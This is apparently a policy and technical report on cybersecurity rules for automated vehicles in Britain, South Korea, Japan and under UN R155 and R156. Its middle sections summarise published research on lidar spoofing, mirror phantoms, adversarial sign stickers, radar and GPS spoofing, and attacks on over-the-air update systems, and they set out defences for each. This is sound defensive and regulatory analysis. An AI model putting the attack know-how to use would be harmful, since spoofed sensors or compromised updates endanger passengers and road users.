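Great Britain made R155 and R156 mandatory for new types of car, van and truck on 1 June 2026, under legislation described in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). All newly registered complete vehicles must comply from 1 June 2027. Manufacturers that already hold the UN approvals can add them to their British approvals.

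Vehicles built in small series are exempt. Most respondents to the government's consultation supported this, commonly because they considered the risks minimal and the costs high for small manufacturers (Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025)). Low production limits how many cars one attack can reach, but it doesn't make each car harder to attack.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle will need authorisation to drive itself as well as type approval. Type approval comes first and covers safety and cybersecurity, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). In June 2026, the government published ten draft safety principles for authorisation. It deliberately left out cyber resilience, which it considers "best dealt with elsewhere" (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026).

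Much of the regulation in other countries does not exist yet. The UK government's call for evidence on its wider self-driving framework, including cybersecurity, closed in March 2026, and the government had not responded by late July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the Automated Vehicles Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

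*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Department for Transport's request for evidence, identifies a gap in R155 that affects every country using it. R155 governs vehicle approval, so it doesn't directly bind the company that runs a remote operating centre. In the earlier example of a robotaxi stuck behind a lorry, the easiest attack was to steal a remote operator's login. If a separate company employs the operators, the carmaker can require security keys by contract, but the approval authority can't order that company to use them.

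Britain plans to deal with this through operator licences, which could cover staff vetting and physical access as well as computers. The department also asked how and when companies should report attacks, which was still undecided.

The regulator will be able to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines, although the government has not yet set the maximum. Withholding safety information or giving false information will be a crime, and senior managers who agree to it could go to prison. This matters for security because the manufacturer usually knows much more about a flaw than the regulator does.

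Passenger services may start before all this is ready. A permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses took effect on 15 May 2026, and as of July the first pilot services were due to carry passengers later that year. Until the licensing rules exist, the security of their operating centres will depend heavily on the conditions in each permit.

### South Korea and Japan

Of the five countries, South Korea has the general AI law most like the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places special duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. These areas include loan decisions and the operation of transport, so a robotaxi's driving system very probably qualifies.

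South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that provide high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. It has no equivalent of Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which names specific attacks on training data and models. A good risk management plan would cover data poisoning, but the company has to identify that risk itself. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €20,000), compared with €15 million under the EU AI Act.

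Korean vehicle law is more specific. Since August 2025, it has required carmakers to obtain government certification of their cybersecurity management systems, starting with new vehicle types. Carmakers still self-certify their vehicles, as in the United States.

Japan applies R155 and R156 through its vehicle safety law. The rules first covered new vehicle types that can receive over-the-air updates, starting in July 2022, and Japan extended them to other vehicles in stages. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use. It contains no penalties and nothing comparable to Article 15, so vehicle law governs the cybersecurity of a Japanese robotaxi, as it does in the EU.

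### One car in three markets

Suppose a German company launches an electric car in early 2027 that can drive itself on motorways. It sells the same model in Europe, the United States and China.

| Market | Who checks its security | When | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An approval authority, or a technical service working for it | Before sale; the management-system certificate lasts up to three years, and the company reports at least annually | Refusal or withdrawal of approval; recall; fines |
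| US, product safety | The company itself; NHTSA if it suspects a defect | No federal check before sale; investigation at any time afterwards | Recall; fines |
| US, supplier origin | The company, by declaration to BIS | Annually; software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Ban on import or sale; fines or prosecution |
| China | Testing and certification bodies under government supervision | Before sale, with later checks on production | Ban on production, import and sale |

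The company can use much of its risk assessment and vulnerability handling work in both Europe and China, but it needs separate approvals. It may also have to build different cars. If a Chinese supplier provides the driving software for the version sold in China, the company generally can't use that software in the version sold in the United States.

### Approval before sale or recalls afterwards?

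Requiring approval before sale is a good way to catch what a manufacturer has failed to do. An assessor who asks for the supplier list, the vulnerability-handling plan or the intrusion test results will notice if any of them is missing, and the company then has to fix the problem before it can sell the car.

It is much worse at catching vulnerabilities nobody knows about yet, because the assessor examines the car at one point in time, and an attack published a month later can make a sound approval out of date.

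A recall doesn't require NHTSA to have foreseen a particular cyberattack or written a rule about it, because a "defect" can be anything that makes a car unreasonably dangerous. But someone has to discover the flaw, and it has to affect safety, so a weakness that lets a stalker track a car's location might not lead to a recall.

The recall system was also designed for parts that fail gradually. If a brake hose fails in one of every 10,000 cars each year, a fleet of 500,000 will have about 50 failures a year, and investigators can spot the pattern. A flaw in the company's update server might cause no incidents for three years and then let an attacker disable all 500,000 cars in one night, so most of the harm would happen before investigators had a pattern to spot.

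The best argument for self-certification is that delay also causes deaths if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is a strong reason not to hold up good cars with slow paperwork, but it is weak evidence about security because it measures how the cars perform in ordinary traffic. A fleet with an excellent safety record can still be vulnerable to attack.

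Europe and China have recalls too, so their main difference from the United States is the extra check before sale. That check seems worth having for security, because one flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. It adds much less protection for the AI model, since an R155 assessor may never test whether a sticker can fool the camera.

The United States could get part of the benefit without approving every vehicle type. It could follow South Korea, where the government certifies a company's security processes and the company certifies its own cars. This would let outsiders examine those processes before the first car is sold.

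## How can a vehicle's sensors be deceived, and do the rules cover it?

A self-driving car locates itself and the things around it with lidar, cameras, radar and satellite positioning. An attacker can mislead the car without breaking into a computer by changing the light or radio waves that reach these sensors. Sending false signals to a sensor is called sensor spoofing. Adversarial examples, such as stickers on road signs, similarly reach the car's AI model through the camera.

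Encryption and digital signatures don't stop these attacks. If a criminal alters data on the cable between a camera and the car's computer, a signature will reveal the change. But if the criminal alters the road sign, the camera sends an accurate picture of the altered sign with a valid signature. The car needs another way to check whether the picture is a reliable guide to the road.

### False echoes in lidar

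Lidar measures distance with laser light. It fires a short pulse, times the echo and calculates

distance = c × delay / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is necessary because the light travels out and back. An echo after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) therefore reads as an object at 10 metres. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions, and the results form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

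An attacker can use a laser to send a false echo to a vehicle's lidar. If the echo arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 10 metres away where there is nothing. Enough of these points in the right shape look like a car. The attacker can also hide a real object by flooding the lidar with false echoes, so that the object's points scatter.

To make a lidar detect a ghost car, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars vary that timing at random, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. If a lidar fires 100 nanoseconds earlier than the attacker expected, a fake echo meant to appear at 10 metres arrives 167 nanoseconds after the pulse, so the point appears at 25 metres. The error changes with each pulse, so the points scatter instead of forming a car. Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, in which each pulse carries a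 pattern, such as a particular gap between two flashes, and the lidar checks the echo for that pattern.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, compared nine lidars. They could draw a chosen shape on only one, the VLP-16, an older model used in most earlier research. They then simulated the attack against five detection models. Without random timing, ghost cars fooled the models in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the attack's average success rate against each model fell to between 16% and 34%.

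The training data mattered as much as the lidar. One detection model had an average error rate of 30% after training on one dataset but 100% after training on another, because the second version recognised a car from as few as ten points. Models that needed so few points were easier to fool with ghosts but harder to blind. A manufacturer that tunes its software against one attack may therefore make the other easier.

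Random timing gave less protection against attacks that hide objects, since those attacks don't depend on predicting when the lidar fires. In a simulation, a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 to 20 metres away, the vehicle hit the car in all ten runs with each of three lidars, but never with a fourth lidar that used fingerprinting.

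Stronger fingerprints reduce a lidar's range, because eye safety limits the laser's power. If a lidar sends four flashes per measurement instead of one, each can have only a quarter of the power, and the range falls by roughly half. Sato and colleagues therefore recommend random timing, which sacrifices less range, and suggest varying the timing as much as possible.

### Lidar attacks on a moving car

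The lidars in that comparison were stationary. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented tests with a moving lidar on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, while a roadside device aimed laser pulses at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. For safety, the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane.

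At 60 km/h, the attack made the detection software miss the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is about the braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time.

The team also designed an attack to get past fingerprinting. At 50 to 70 metres, the attack hid the pedestrian every time, whereas the software always detected the pedestrian without it. The results at close range are much less informative because, between 20 and 30 metres at 60 km/h, the software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without it.

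Because a person was driving, these runs measured what the software detected, not how a self-driving car would react. To test the reaction, the team used a development vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h under attack. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist.

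The equipment was expensive, and the team tested it only on a flat, straight road with a lidar at a known height. An attack that hides objects also leaves a distinctive random pattern of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily. Recovering the hidden scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining points as nearly random noise and tries to rebuild the scene from the sensor's fuller light signal instead. A car that detects the attack may therefore have to slow down and rely on its other sensors.

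### Phantoms made with mirrors

An attacker can create a false object with a mirror instead of a laser. If a lidar beam hits a mirror 6 metres away, bounces to a wall 4 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the light travels 20 metres and the lidar calculates a distance of 10 metres. It places the wall straight ahead, 4 metres behind the mirror.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) deceived a car's lidar outdoors with mirrors that cost about $60. The mirrors reflected the lidar's beams onto the car's own side, which produced a phantom object in the path of its turn. A real vehicle running Autoware braked for it. Mirrors can also deflect the beams away from a real object, such as a traffic cone, so that the lidar doesn't detect it.

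Random timing and fingerprinting don't help here, because every echo comes from the lidar's own pulse. The best available clue is geometry. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds large flat surfaces and checks for points that appear behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar can't directly see anything behind it. The phantom is also darker than the real object, because the light loses strength at the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects 80% of the light each time, only 64% remains.

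On nine recordings of the real mirror attack, the software removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on average, which is fast enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second. The researchers tested its effect on driving only in simulation. Without the defence, the simulated car stopped for the phantom every time, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. With the defence, there were no false stops or crashes in the attack that Yahia and colleagues had demonstrated. The software doesn't address mirrors that hide objects, curved or moving mirrors, or bad weather.

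### Altered signs and the camera

A camera records the colour and brightness of light, and a trained model identifies objects in the picture. Strong light can dazzle the camera, and a printed pattern can make the model overlook a sign or detect one that isn't there. Manufacturers can train the model on altered images and compare successive pictures for suspicious changes, such as a stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign for half a second.

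*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered speed-limit signs could consistently mislead one commercial car system in real driving conditions, but not that the attack would work on other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They used three published methods to make stickers intended to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. The cars' models were secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two well-known types of detection model, hoping the stickers would also work on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, and drove past each altered sign three times.

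In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never worked. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, they worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Chance is unlikely to explain 28 combinations with no successes, although three failed runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

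The researchers found one likely reason for the difference. They showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to pass off a fake one. If a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, a sticker that defeats each attempt 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of defeating all ten. If the car has a 10% chance of accepting a fake sign at each attempt, the probability that it accepts the fake at least once in ten attempts is about 65%.

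However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The cars' models probably also differed from the ones the researchers used to design the stickers.

The tests took place at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They measured which signs the cars displayed to the driver, not how a self-driving car would behave, and they didn't include fake signs.

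### Radar and satellite positioning

Car radar typically sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and compares the echo with the wave it is sending at that moment. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond and the echo from a stationary object is 5 megahertz below the outgoing wave, the round trip took half a microsecond, so the object is 75 metres away. Movement also shifts the frequency, which lets the radar measure speed.

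A transmitter that imitates a radar's wave can make an object appear at a distance where there is none, and strong noise can drown out real echoes. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes radars that vary their frequency pattern at random to make the wave harder to imitate. Like random timing in lidar, this defence can't stop every attack. Small patches on an object can also mislead a model that interprets radar data, without any transmitter.

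A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can block them or replace them with false ones. An error of a tenth of a microsecond in an arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 metres.

Authentication helps more with satellite navigation than with lidar or cameras, because the satellites send messages that a receiver can check. The EU's Galileo system has offered free authentication of its navigation messages since July 2025. But an attacker may be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which changes the calculated position even though the messages are authentic. The receiver can also compare its position with data from the car's motion sensors. If the satellite position shifts 40 metres to the left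 but the motion sensors recorded no turn, at least one of them is wrong.

An earlier survey, also called *SoK* (2022), considered GPS spoofing more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing. Interference with satellite positioning also happens outside research. In April 2024, GPS interference prevented two Finnair flights from landing at Tartu, Estonia, and the airline suspended the route for about a month. A car has more landmarks to check its position against than an aircraft in cloud, but the incident shows that designers of positioning systems can't assume the signal will always be available.

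Many self-driving vehicles also locate themselves by matching lidar scans with each other or with a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to shift the vehicle's estimated position, even in places with plenty of landmarks. They then used motion sensors to detect the attack and reduce the position error.

### When combining sensors helps

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. It can defeat an attack on one of them, since a pedestrian who disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. How well it works depends on how much weight the software gives each sensor.

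A common method of combining position estimates gives more weight to the more precise ones, in proportion to 1/σ², where σ (sigma) is an estimate's expected error. Suppose an attack shifts a car's satellite position by 3 metres. If the satellite receiver's expected error is 1 metre and the lidar's is 0.1 metres, their weights are 1 and 100. The combined position is wrong by 3/101 metres, or about 3 centimetres.

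In heavy snow, the lidar's expected error might grow to 3 metres, which reduces its weight to 1/9. The combined position is then wrong by 2.7 metres, most of the width of a traffic lane, because the software still relies on the deceived satellite receiver when the lidar becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack timed for moments when false satellite signals can override the other sensors in this way.

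If a car brakes whenever either the lidar or the camera detects an obstacle, a false detection by one sensor is enough to stop it. Requiring both to agree means that hiding an object from one sensor is enough to cause a crash. Real systems use more complicated rules, but their designers still have to decide what the car does when sensors disagree. Slowing down early is usually safer than trusting one sensor and continuing at full speed.

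Attackers can also target several sensors together. Zhang and colleagues describe physical objects designed to evade both camera and lidar, and false lidar points designed to dominate the combined result. Adding sensors makes an attack harder, but if the same laser technique works on both lidars, a second lidar helps less than a different type of sensor.

### Do these attacks threaten cars on the road?

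The experiments provide different amounts of evidence about real driving:

| Study | Real equipment | Effect on a self-driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, lidar comparison | Stationary lidars | Simulation only, at 40 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues, road tests | Lidar on a car with a human driver, up to 60 km/h | Real vehicle, at up to 5 km/h for hiding and 15 km/h for ghosts |
| Yahia and colleagues, mirrors | Lidar on a test vehicle | Real vehicle, which braked for a phantom |
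| Bouferroum and colleagues, mirror defence | Recordings of the mirror attack | Simulation only |
| Wang and colleagues, signs | Four production cars at 8 km/h | Not tested; the researchers checked the sign display |

After their road tests, Sato and colleagues saw no major technical obstacle to attacking self-driving vehicles on public roads. They had aimed accurately at a moving lidar, which earlier critics could reasonably have doubted they could do, and made a real self-driving vehicle crash.

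Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in their survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Many attacks also have to work in successive images, because tracking software ignores brief errors. A fake object usually has to appear close to the car to cause hard braking, and nearby objects are harder to fake because a real one would produce many more points.

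*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to lead a camera-based car along a wrong route by using another vehicle to mislead it continuously, but the physical test used a small model car called a Donkey Car.

The sceptics have the better case on sticker attacks against today's production cars, where Wang and colleagues measured a low success rate. The case for concern is stronger for lidar, because the laser attack worked at 60 km/h and the mirror attack needs only cheap materials. None of the experiments in the table used a commercial robotaxi with its full set of sensors, so they can't show how often an attack on one would succeed, but they do give its manufacturer reason to test for such attacks.

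### What Annex 5 of R155 covers

Four entries in Annex 5, the threat list in UNECE's R155, bear on sensors:

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages that imitate a genuine sender, including satellite-positioning messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| 16.3 | "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access |
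| 20.3 | Tampering with monitoring systems | Access control; comparing data from different sources could also help |
| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, including of information that a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Entry 4.1 covers false satellite-positioning messages by name. Its mitigation is useful but incomplete, since delayed genuine signals can pass an authenticity check. The entry also names messages between vehicles, which have a similar problem because a vehicle with a valid key can send false data with a valid signature. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false shared data made a car in the next lane seem to be in the victim's lane. In simulation, the victim braked on 9 of 12 clear roads. The study's defence detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs.

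Entry 16.3 could cover laser attacks on lidar if "sensors" means any sensor on the car. But "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems, in which case the entry would cover something like a wireless tyre-pressure sensor but not lidar. The heading above the entry is about the vehicle's connectivity, which favours this narrower reading. The listed mitigation also fits lidar badly, because a lidar has to accept light from outside and can't authenticate it.

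Entry 32.1 of R155 comes closest to covering the altered sign. It lists "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes the magnetic field that the sensor measures without altering the sensor's electronics, just as a sticker changes the light that reaches a camera. This shows that R155 doesn't limit cyberattacks to hacking.

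But the entry's heading refers to "physical manipulation of systems", and its other examples involve adding or replacing hardware on the vehicle. Altered signs and adversarial patches probably fall outside the entry, because a road sign isn't part of the vehicle, and covering every object a camera might photograph would make the heading almost meaningless. A patch stuck onto the camera lens would be much easier to bring within the entry.

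The general duty to consider "any other relevant risk" covers altered signs and adversarial patches where they could affect the vehicle's safety, although R155 does not name them. The same is true of mirrors, and of laser attacks if the narrow reading of entry 16.3 is right. A manufacturer could object that R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a sticker is neither electronic nor attached to a component. This reads the definition too narrowly, because the sticker exploits a weakness in software that runs on the car's electronics, and R155 defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person. The magnet example also supports the broader reading.

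R155 expressly requires the authority to refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't considered the risks from a threat listed in Annex 5. For an unlisted threat, the authority first has to establish that the risk was relevant. The published experiments make that easier for a robotaxi that relies on lidar or reads signs with a camera.

The manufacturer must also find its own defence, because access control and authentication don't stop these attacks. The most useful measure in the annex is comparing data from different sources, but it appears as a suggestion next to entry 20.3, far from the entries on sensors. R155 doesn't require a car to have more than one type of sensor.

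In Wang and colleagues' tests of stickers, 28 combinations failed and two succeeded. One car ignored two of the altered stop signs in every run, although the only other car tested on stop signs recognised them every time. A manufacturer might cite the 28 failures to rate the risk from stickers as low, but the two successes are a good reason not to accept that rating without tests on the manufacturer's own vehicle. An authority can ask for such a test despite the rating.

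## How are over-the-air updates secured, and when do they need new approval?

An attacker who takes over a carmaker's update system could change the software in a whole fleet, whereas a laser or a sticker can deceive only the cars that pass it. Disabling the update system would also be dangerous, because the carmaker can use it to repair the fleet overnight.

### One update, from the developer to the brakes

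Suppose a robotaxi company wants to send new braking software to 5,000 cars. Its developers write the code, and a build server turns it into a file that the car's brake computer can run. An attacker who gets into the build server can add malicious code before the company signs the file, and the update will then carry a genuine signature. Attackers did this to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised update. To prevent this, the robotaxi company can require two people to approve every change. It can also build the software on two separate servers and check that the files match.

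To sign the file, the company calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which the car checks with a matching public key. This protects the file on its way through servers and mobile networks. But anyone who steals the secret key can sign anything, so the key is safest on a secure device with no internet connection.

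The company can't keep every key offline. A server has to tell each car which software it needs, at any hour, and sign those instructions. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates from New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute, deals with this by using two repositories:

- The **image repository** lists all the software the company has released, with hashes. The company signs this list with offline keys.
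- The **director repository** decides which car gets which software, and signs its instructions with an online key.

The brake computer installs version 42 only if both repositories list it with the same hash. A thief with the director's key therefore couldn't add malicious code, but could withhold updates or choose released versions that work badly together, which may still be dangerous. A thief with the image repository's key could sign malicious code, but no car would install it without an instruction from the director.

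Uptane also lets the company require several signatures for its most important lists, such as the one that names the valid keys. Suppose it requires signatures from two of three keys, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the probability that at least two are stolen in a year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If all three keys are in one safe, the probability is about 1%, the same as for a single key.

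Some small computers in a car can't handle all these checks. Uptane lets them check only the director's signature and rely on the car's main update computer for the rest. An attacker who controlled that computer and had the director's key could install anything on them, so this option is more appropriate for parts like seat heaters than for brakes.

A valid signature doesn't prove that software is current. If version 37 had a flaw that the company fixed in version 38, an attacker could send the car version 37, with its genuine signature, and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the brake computer stores the number of the newest version it has accepted and rejects anything older. An attacker could also keep sending an old list so that the car never detects version 42. Uptane's lists therefore have expiry dates, which work only if the car has a reliable clock.

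Installation is safest when the car is parked. Tesla's *Software Updates*, part of an owner's manual, warns that nobody can drive the car while software is installing. The car also needs a way to recover if installation fails. According to Volvo Cars' *Software Updates*, a Volvo then returns to the last installed version.

Going back to an earlier version could conflict with the ban on older versions. One solution is to store version 42 alongside version 41 and raise the minimum allowed version only after 42 has started correctly. If a fault appears a week later, the company can release the old code again as version 43. Tesla doesn't let owners go back to an earlier version.

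The last check happens every time the brake computer starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it. This secure start-up detects software that someone changed outside the update system, for example through a cable. It doesn't detect an attacker who takes over a genuine program while it is running.

### The Jeep and the servers

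In 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep that lacked one of these signature checks. They reached its entertainment system over the mobile network, through an open port that required no password. The entertainment system couldn't send messages to the brakes, but it could rewrite the software on a neighbouring chip that could. That chip didn't check signatures, so it accepted the researchers' version.

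Fiat Chrysler mailed USB sticks to owners of the 1.4 million recalled vehicles instead of repairing them over the air. Owners could also go to a dealer. The mobile operator blocked the open port on its network, which worked much faster than mailing the sticks. The mailing also taught owners to follow mailed instructions to plug in a USB stick, and an attacker could imitate such a mailing.

Some more recent flaws were in carmakers' servers. In 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found that they could unlock, start and locate any of millions of Kias in about 30 seconds, using only its number plate. Later that year, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a Subaru employee portal that gave them similar control over cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, along with a year of each car's location history. Both companies fixed the flaws, Subaru within a day.

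These researchers used ordinary remote commands and didn't need to change any software, so signed updates would not have stopped them. A carmaker has to protect every server that can send commands to a car, as well as the one that distributes updates.

### What R156 requires

R156, the UN regulation on vehicle software updates, doesn't name any of these techniques. Its original version, in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires manufacturers to protect updates so as to "reasonably prevent" manipulation. Uptane would be a good way to do this, but manufacturers can use another design. R156 doesn't expressly require protection against a single stolen key.

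The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. The system must identify every software version and any other systems an update could affect, and confirm that the update is compatible with each target car's last known configuration. If 300 of the 5,000 robotaxis have a different brake computer, the company must know this before it releases version 42. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists ISO 24089 as the closest international standard.

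The Official Journal of the European Union's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021) keeps existing approvals valid when the update certificate expires. R156 is more lenient in this respect than R155, under which losing a cybersecurity certificate can lead to the withdrawal of vehicle approvals.

For each update, the manufacturer must record the update's purpose, which systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, whether the update affects that approval, and whether the manufacturer asked an authority to approve it. The manufacturer must also confirm that the software passed its tests. An authority can use these records to check a decision not to seek approval.

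The manufacturer can link software to approvals with an RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so an R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under Regulation 79, which covers steering. Inspectors can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and hashes that belong to each number. The number alone doesn't prove which software is running, so the manufacturer must protect the number against unauthorised changes and be able to compare the car's software with the register.

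The original R156 let manufacturers choose whether to use these numbers. In November 2025, the UN vehicle forum adopted a stricter version by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). Under the interpretation in a document from the same source, updates to registered vehicles will require a number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update process, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. In February 2026, the carmakers' association OICA doubted that writing the numbers into each UN regulation would add much (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2026).

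R156 is more specific about installation. The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover from a failure, either by restoring the previous version or by entering a safe state. If installing during a journey could be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the car while the update installs. An update that requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control.

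Before installation, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions won't be available. Afterwards, it must be able to tell the user whether the update succeeded. R156 doesn't require the user's consent. Its definition of a user covers drivers, owners and fleet staff but apparently not people who are only passengers, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to tell someone riding in a robotaxi about a recent update to the braking software.

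### The update threats in R155

Entries 12 and 13 in Annex 5 of R155 cover attacks on updates. The last column shows how the techniques described above would apply.

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Possible technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | Compromised over-the-air updates, including fabricated software | Secure update procedures | Matching lists from two repositories |
| 12.2 | The same for updates by cable or other local means | Secure update procedures | The same signature checks in the car |
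| 12.3 | Manipulation of software before the update process | Secure update procedures | Two-person approval; comparison of two builds |
| 12.4 | Compromised cryptographic keys | Security controls for storing keys | Offline keys; several signatures |
| 13.1 | An attack on a server or network that blocks updates | Server security and recovery measures | Backup servers; lists that expire |

The main benefit of dividing the keys is that it limits the damage after a theft, whereas the mitigation for entry 12.4 only makes theft less likely. UNECE covers downgrades in a different entry, 6.3, and lists checks of a message's authenticity and integrity as the mitigation. Old software can pass both checks because it is genuine and unaltered. A manufacturer that follows only the listed mitigation could leave its cars open to downgrades, but R155 requires another measure where the listed one isn't sufficient.

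### When an update changes the approved car

The EU included R156 in its type-approval rules partly because an update to one system can affect other approved systems, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. R156 therefore requires the manufacturer to check whether each update changes the information filed for approval, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval.

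If the update affects the car's technical performance or documentation under R156, the manufacturer must notify the authority that approved it. The authority can accept that the car still complies, or require a further test report. R155 has a similar rule for changes that affect cybersecurity. Under EU type-approval law, a change to the approval file is a "revision" if it needs no new tests or inspections, and generally an "extension" if it does. A change too large for an extension needs a new approval. If the manufacturer uses an RXSWIN, an extension or new approval also requires a new RXSWIN.

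These procedures suit cars still in production better than cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers wanted to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to registered vehicles. A manufacturer that stops building a model in 2027 and wants to improve its emergency braking in 2031 would need to extend the approval of a car it no longer makes. Proposals from spring 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that approvals can still be extended after production ends. They would also allow separate approvals for the software in new and registered vehicles.

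### A library patch and a retrained model

Suppose the robotaxi company finds a flaw in a communications library, ready-made code that handles messages from remote operators. An attacker could use the flaw to run commands on the car. The patch changes 12 lines of code and doesn't change how the car drives.

The company checks which systems use the library, tests the patch and records the result. The driving tests still cover the car, so the company probably doesn't need to extend the approval for the car's driving system. If the library is part of the software behind an RXSWIN, the RXSWIN can stay the same, but the company must enter the new version and hash in the register.

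R155 is less clear about the patch. The company must notify the authority of every modification of the vehicle type that affects cybersecurity performance, which includes closing a security hole. Read literally, this duty would cover even a tiny patch. On a narrower reading, the company would not need to notify the authority, because the patch restores the security the authority had already approved. The company would be wise to agree on an interpretation with its authority before it has an urgent flaw to fix.

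Now suppose the company retrains the model that detects cyclists. The new model recognises them at dusk from 48 metres instead of 40, so the car brakes earlier. But it also mistakes some roadside bushes for cyclists, so the car brakes for them too.

The old braking results no longer apply to this car, even if the braking code is unchanged. The company should notify the authority and expect to need new tests and an extension of the approval. Checking which files changed would be a poor way to decide this, because a small change to a model's weights can alter braking more than completely rewriting the communications library.

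New tests can take from a day to several years. To be 95% confident that the car brakes for no reason less than once every 10,000 kilometres, the company has to drive about 30,000 kilometres without this happening. A hundred cars that each cover 300 kilometres a day can do this in one day. For a fault that must occur less than once every 10 million kilometres, the same cars would need 1,000 days. The company would then have to rely heavily on simulation and recorded journeys, whose value depends on the situations they include.

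### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on modifications apply to high-risk systems under Annex III, such as one that controls a city's traffic lights, but not to the robotaxi's driving software.

Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for such a change, even if the provider doesn't intend to sell the modified system to anyone else.

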